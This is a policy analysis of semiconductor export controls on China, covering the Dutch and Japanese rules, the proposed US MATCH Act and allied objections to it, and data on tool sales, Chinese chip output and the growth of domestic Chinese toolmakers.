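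Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China. The Dutch trade minister's letter to parliament in March 2023 mentioned neither China nor ASML, and Japan's minister said the controls were not aimed at any particular country. Japan's rule requires a licence for every destination but has a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, which do not include China. This has a similar effect to naming China but causes less diplomatic offence. Fear of retaliation was reasonable. Three days after the Dutch rule appeared, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would require licences.

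Because the Dutch rules name no country, they cannot openly presume denial for Chinese fabs, so the published texts may make Dutch policy look softer than it is. CSIS noted that the Dutch government could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. Dutch officials did sometimes refuse exports, as when they partially withdrew ASML's licence for two newer scanners. Khan also wanted legislators to check how officials used their discretion, which is much harder when the policy is unpublished.

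### From exemption to compulsion

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many tools made abroad, including tools that contain chips produced with American technology, as nearly all modern tools do. The rule exempted tools exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not those from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Khan wanted Washington to use such rules sparingly, though he thought threatening to use them could help in bargaining. The exemption fits that view fairly well, since it spared the two main allies that had adopted their own controls and gave them a reason to keep those controls.

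The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, would make the exemption conditional. The first House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives American officials 60 days to list the tools and fabs it covers and requires them to begin talks with supplier countries immediately. After 150 days, they must certify that every such country controls the listed tools for all of China and denies licences for sales and servicing at the listed fabs. If any country falls short, the United States must extend its own controls to that country's exports. Officials can delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is making verifiable progress.

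Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a bill whose main targets include immersion scanners and other deep ultraviolet lithography machines. It would ban exports of these machines to all of China and place restrictions on five named Chinese chip firms. The United States makes no scanners that it could withhold, but the bill would also let officials restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American parts. That could be effective against ASML, whose machines, as Khan noted in 2020, contain American components and intellectual property.

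A House committee softened the bill in April. Its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days, changes denial to a presumption of denial, and requires a licence for servicing. It is closer to Khan's proposal in two other ways. Officials must consider whether China or another country of concern already makes a comparable tool in high volume, which corresponds to Khan's condition that allies control only what China cannot make. They must also consider parts such as light sources, optics and lasers.

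Supporters say the bill would complete what the 2023 understanding began. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) argues that it closes the gap between American and allied controls. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that without these tools China cannot make its own chips, probably for years. This overstates the effect of a sales ban, because Chinese fabs already own many scanners. The servicing rule matters more for those machines, as Khan and Flynn argued in 2020. Supporters also want the policy to last. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that an administration can now change the controls at will, while a statute would be much harder to undo. The House bill, however, would expire after five years.

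Just Security makes the best case for combining pressure with cooperation. It supports passing the MATCH Act together with the STRIDE Act, which would have the State Department coordinate controls with allies. It envisions a group of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which is Khan's proposed forum without Britain. Congress set a precedent for the pressure in 1951, when it threatened to end aid to countries that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Those countries belonged at the time to a voluntary group that agreed on which exports to control.

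The Dutch object mainly to the United States deciding their policy. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it," according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026) and has announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

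葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls proposed in the MATCH Act could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies must settle export controls by consultation rather than have one side impose them. According to a European official cited by 葉, the White House has replied only that the bill is Congress's initiative.

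Beijing objects too, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). It has also prepared a legal response in regulations issued in April 2026, which Just Security explains let China forbid foreign companies operating there from obeying foreign rules it considers unjustified. ASML could then break Chinese law by following American law. Khan had warned that extraterritorial rules were hard to enforce and were imposed on allies, and this conflict makes both problems worse. If The Hague adopted the same controls, ASML would be obeying its own government, and Beijing would have less reason to invoke the regulations.

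Like Khan's proposal, the bill starts with diplomacy and turns to compulsion only if cooperation fails. It also lets Washington lift its controls once an ally matches them. But Khan wanted to save compulsion for grave cases, while the bill would apply it automatically against two governments that already restrict most of the same machines. The deadline is also short. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took nearly six months to put its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. Khan would have offered toolmakers money for their losses, whereas the bill only requires officials to assess what incentives might persuade allies.

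By early December 2026 the bill was close to a vote as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval its backers needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The version he approved has the original 150-day deadline and the milder rule on servicing, under which ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China. Sjoerdsma has told the Dutch parliament that his main priority is getting the measure removed from the defence bill.

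## Tool sales and Chinese chipmaking after the 2023 rules

Chinese companies bought more foreign chipmaking tools after the new controls, spending $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales in China have since weakened, and Chinese toolmakers now supply more of their home market, though hardly any of its scanners. SMIC can make 7 nm chips with imported immersion scanners, but China still makes far fewer AI chips than American companies do.

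### What China bought

The $38 billion figure comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the result of an 11-month inquiry that ended in October 2025. The committee obtained sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. It took the companies' figures as accurate and did not look for illegal sales. Because the firms' financial years end at different times, the totals show how much sales rose but not exactly when. The committee's percentages imply that China spent about $23 billion in 2022, and that its share of the five firms' revenue rose from 25 to 39 percent in two years.

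The table gives China's share of revenue at three of the firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 29% | 36% | 24% (January–March) | about 20% (company forecast) |
| Tokyo Electron | – | 44% | 34% (January–March) | 27% (January–March) |
| Lam Research | 26% | 42% | 43% (July–September) | 35% (July–September) |

The 2024 figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron come from the committee, as reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), which also gives 36 percent for Applied Materials. ASML's 2023 figure, from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), may exclude services. Lam's first two figures are derived from the committee's data, which imply that its Chinese revenue rose from about $4.4 billion to $6.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules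 Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports Chinese revenue of $2.89 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Lam says that American licence rules have already reduced its Chinese revenue.

ASML's machine sales to China fell less sharply in 2025 than China's share of its total machine sales. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* reports that this share, which excludes services, fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. Applied to the totals in ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, those percentages imply that sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. ASML's machine sales worldwide rose by €2.7 billion in the same year. Khan had expected customers elsewhere to make up for lost Chinese sales, and at ASML they did. But the company attributes the growth to demand for AI chips, which would probably have brought much of it anyway.

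Trade statistics by country of origin understate American toolmakers' sales to China, because these firms increasingly ship from factories abroad. A tool from Lam's factory in Malaysia, for example, may be recorded as a Malaysian import even though an American company earns the revenue. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales of chipmaking tools to China were 1.1 times the value of US exports of such tools to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift to foreign factories was originally a legal way around controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

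### Why purchases rose and then fell

According to Caixin Global, China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, when the Dutch rule came into force. CSIS thinks Chinese buyers brought purchases forward because they expected more controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese chipmakers would soon buy less while they put the tools they already had to use. In August a Lam executive also described stockpiling. Many of the machines were probably not yet installed.

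But some toolmakers told the House Select Committee on the CCP that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, and that the toolmakers had made up the lost revenue by shipping orders Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. By this account, much of the surge was late delivery. Either explanation would account for a jump in 2023, and revenue figures can't be used to tell them apart because they show when a company recorded a sale but not when the customer ordered the machine.

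Many sales were for making older chips, which the controls were not meant to restrict. In 2024, 64 percent of the dry scanners ASML sold went to China, up from 36 percent in 2022. These scanners print chip patterns without water between the lens and the wafer, and are mostly used on older production lines. CSIS argues that fear of Chinese overcapacity has made foreign chipmakers wary of building such lines, and that toolmakers therefore sell more of the equipment to China.

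Immersion scanners are harder to classify, because the same machine can make 28 nm or 7 nm chips. China bought 26 percent of those ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. After the Dutch restricted the newest models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Officially, most of these went to fabs making older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some went to advanced production, but its data do not show how many. SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and they could use many kinds of tool on both advanced and older lines.

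The recent decline has different causes for different tools. *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (ifeng, 2026) reports that five Japanese toolmakers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record. Sales fell about 20 percent for the three that make tools for building circuits on wafers, including Tokyo Electron. Yet the Chinese tool market was almost unchanged, at $49.3 billion in 2025 against $49.6 billion in 2024. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) attributes the Japanese decline to Chinese competition. That is plausible for etching tools, where Chinese firms have gained a lot of ground, but it cannot explain ASML's decline, because Chinese fabs have no comparable domestic scanner to buy. Earlier stockpiling and the Dutch restrictions are more likely causes of ASML's decline.

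Japanese firms that sell tools for the later stages of chipmaking did better. 齐 (2026), in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, reports that sales to China grew by about 20 percent at Advantest, which makes machines for testing chips, and by nearly 10 percent at Disco.

### Whether allied firms took American business

Khan's main argument against the US acting alone was that foreign rivals would take the sales American firms gave up. The House Select Committee on the CCP came closest to testing this by counting sales to Chinese companies that were already on one of three US restricted lists when they bought. In 2024, ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, together more than three times the two firms' 2022 total. The three American firms sold them $786 million, 56 percent less than in 2022. A footnote in the committee's report instead gives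 a 16 percent increase for these American sales, possibly because the committee confused two measures.

Little of ASML's increase can have come from replacing American tools, since no American firm makes scanners. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, but it also sells tracks, which American firms do not. Its $1.23 billion is therefore the most it could have taken from American firms among these customers that year, and the true figure is probably much lower. The lists also grew. YMTC was added to one in December 2022, so Tokyo Electron's later sales to it count towards the increase even if YMTC bought no more than before.

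American firms kept much of their Chinese business by selling to companies that Washington had not yet listed. Lam's sales to listed customers fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025, including those not yet listed when they bought, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of these newer customers were standing in for the listed ones. US officials also approved many sales to SMIC under the lenient policy of 2020. One toolmaker requested 196 licences between 2021 and 2024. Officials granted 110, refused 22, and either left the rest pending or returned them without a decision.

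CSET found that Japan lost world market share in both dry etching and deposition between 2019 and 2024, while China gained. Japan's share should have risen if Tokyo Electron had replaced American tools on a large scale. Japan did gain share, and Lam lost it, in dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, but that market is worth only about $300 million a year. CSET's figures are worldwide, so they might not show a shift from American to Japanese suppliers inside China.

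Together these figures suggest that Japanese firms took some American business, but that Chinese toolmakers were the larger threat. This fits the allies' reported promise not to replace the American tools. Khan's warning about foreign rivals may have been right for the period without that promise, but that period lasted only a few months.

### What Chinese fabs have made

SMIC was making chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for Huawei by 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Without EUV scanners, it has to rely on multi-patterning, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. The committee believes this may make SMIC much less efficient and greatly reduce its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, but it gives no yield figure.

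This is close to what Khan expected, since he thought a ban on EUV scanners alone would hold China at 7 nm. But that limit is not absolute. Before the Dutch restricted ASML's newest immersion scanners in late 2023, China bought models that the committee says can make 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm chips. The committee also cites press reports from February 2024 that China was close to producing 5 nm chips. ASML told the committee that such chips would also need advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield would probably be "economically unjustifiable". A state that subsidises its fabs may accept losses that a commercial company would not. Controls on deposition and etching tools therefore matter even where the EUV ban holds, which supports Khan's case for restricting more than lithography.

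Estimates of volume vary widely. The committee collected three for Huawei's Ascend chips, which run AI software and are the main product of China's advanced fabs.

| Source of the estimate | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US government | No more than 200,000 Ascend chips |
| Financial Times | Equivalent to 250,000 of the 910C, the most powerful model |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 800,000 of the 910C |

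The highest estimate includes chips made possible by a stockpile that Huawei may have obtained through a foundry's breach of export controls, so it is a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can produce. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, remained scarce. For comparison, the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Many were Nvidia models with two to four times the performance of a 910C.

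Based on those numbers, the controls appear to have limited how many chips China can make more than how advanced its best manufacturing process is. The committee also found that Chinese capacity for advanced processors has grown only a little since 2020. But scanners are not the only constraint. If memory limits Huawei's output, the company could have more scanners and still make few additional AI chips.

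Khan also predicted that losing immersion scanners as well would eventually push Chinese fabs back to 90 nm at best. That forecast remains untested. China has bought more of those scanners since he wrote, and it will still own them even if the allies tighten their controls.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese firms have made their largest gains outside lithography. CSET compared world market shares using data from the research firm TechInsights.

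| Type of tool | China's share, 2024 | Change since 2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping | 35% | +17 |
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 |
| Physical vapour deposition, which coats a wafer with metal or other material | 10% | +9 |
| Planarization | about 11% in 2023 | +8 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | +6 |
| Atomic layer deposition | under 1% | No gain |
| Lithography | 4% of i-line scanners, an older type | Almost none overall |

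American firms still had 59 percent of the dry etching market and 86 percent of the physical vapour deposition market in 2024. These shares are counted by who owns a company rather than where it is based. Mattson, the leading supplier of dry stripping tools, is based in America, but Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. China's 35 percent share therefore includes technology that it acquired rather than developed. CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and does not measure what a particular company can do.

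Inside China the gains are larger. The research firm MIR, cited by ifeng, found that Chinese suppliers' share of spending on tools for building circuits rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025. In etching it rose from 10 to 37 percent. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reports similar figures from a Chinese analysis firm, with domestic tools making up 23 percent of purchases by value and 35 percent of installed equipment. Lower prices for Chinese machines could explain the gap between those two figures. Estimates for the same year also differ, so trends within one series are more reliable than comparisons between series. For 2023, CSIS calculated a domestic share of 9.6 percent, while the investment research firm Bernstein estimated about 15 percent.

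China's 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion lithography scanners by 2025, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found no commercially viable one as of October that year. The Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng had reportedly built a prototype that SMIC was testing. SiCarrier, the state-owned toolmaker that owns Yuliangsheng and has close ties to Huawei, had recently raised $2.8 billion for one of its subsidiaries. The prototype is an advance on 2021, when Chinese immersion scanners were still a plan, but a fab needs machines that run quickly and reliably for years.

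Khan reported that commercial Chinese EUV scanners were at least ten years away. That period ends in about 2030, so the forecast can't be fully tested yet. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese scanner makers had made little significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). But he has an interest in reassuring investors, and Chinese work on scanners is partly secret. CSIS notes that Huawei filed an EUV patent in 2022, and that an employee who stole ASML trade secrets reportedly went to work there. A machine that Huawei built for its own use would not show up in market shares or company accounts.

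### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking

CSET, where Khan made his original proposal, now says that American and allied controls sped up China's drive to make its own tools. Fabs that lose foreign suppliers turn to Chinese ones, which can spend the extra revenue on research. The timing offers some support, since China's share of the planarization market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after Washington cut off China's advanced fabs. The main Chinese supplier, Hwatsing, says that SMIC and YMTC use its machines and that this helps its research. It also credits American controls, but adds that a recent worldwide tool shortage has led more Chinese firms to buy at home.

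The threat of controls can encourage buyers to replace American suppliers even while sales remain legal. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. It was reacting to the US government's 2018 decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. More recently, industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were asking toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

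In the CSIS analysis, Gregory Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools, but he doubts that they helped it do so much faster. The 2015 plan already called for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production by 2020 and 30 percent for 20 to 14 nm by 2025. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew rapidly before and after the controls, but more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that these firms may already have been receiving nearly as much money as they could use, while the 2022 rules cut them off from American parts and expertise. He also offers a less favourable explanation, that stockpiling foreign tools left Chinese fabs with less need for domestic ones.

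Allen argues more broadly that China made its greatest progress where there were no controls. It now dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although Washington never restricted those machines. This shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without export controls pushing it to, but solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, as Allen says, so it doesn't follow that controls have no effect. Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons between chipmaking tools. Chinese firms have gained little in scanners and atomic layer deposition, which the allies restrict, but those are also among the hardest tools to make.

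On the day ASML published the results Fouquet was discussing, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act's wider ban would speed up Chinese development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). His statement and Fouquet's are compatible if Chinese firms lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. The House Select Committee on the CCP draws the opposite conclusion and, like Khan in 2021, wants a ban broad enough that China would have to replace every kind of tool at once. It argues that partial controls let Chinese toolmakers replace a few kinds at a time while they learn from fabs that expand using imported machines.

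Comparing fabs would be a better test than comparing industries. The American rules of October 2022 restricted ordinary tools for Chinese fabs at 14 nm but not for many at 28 nm. Researchers could pick one type of tool that both groups use, such as a planarization tool, and compare how much each group spent on Chinese models before and after that date. Both groups operate under the same industrial policy, and the tool is equally hard to make for either. If the Chinese share rose much faster at the restricted fabs, the controls would be the likely cause. The comparison would not account for fabs that may switch early because they expect to lose access, as YMTC did. It would also need sales records from Chinese toolmakers that identify each buyer, and CSET's data do not even record where each tool was sold.
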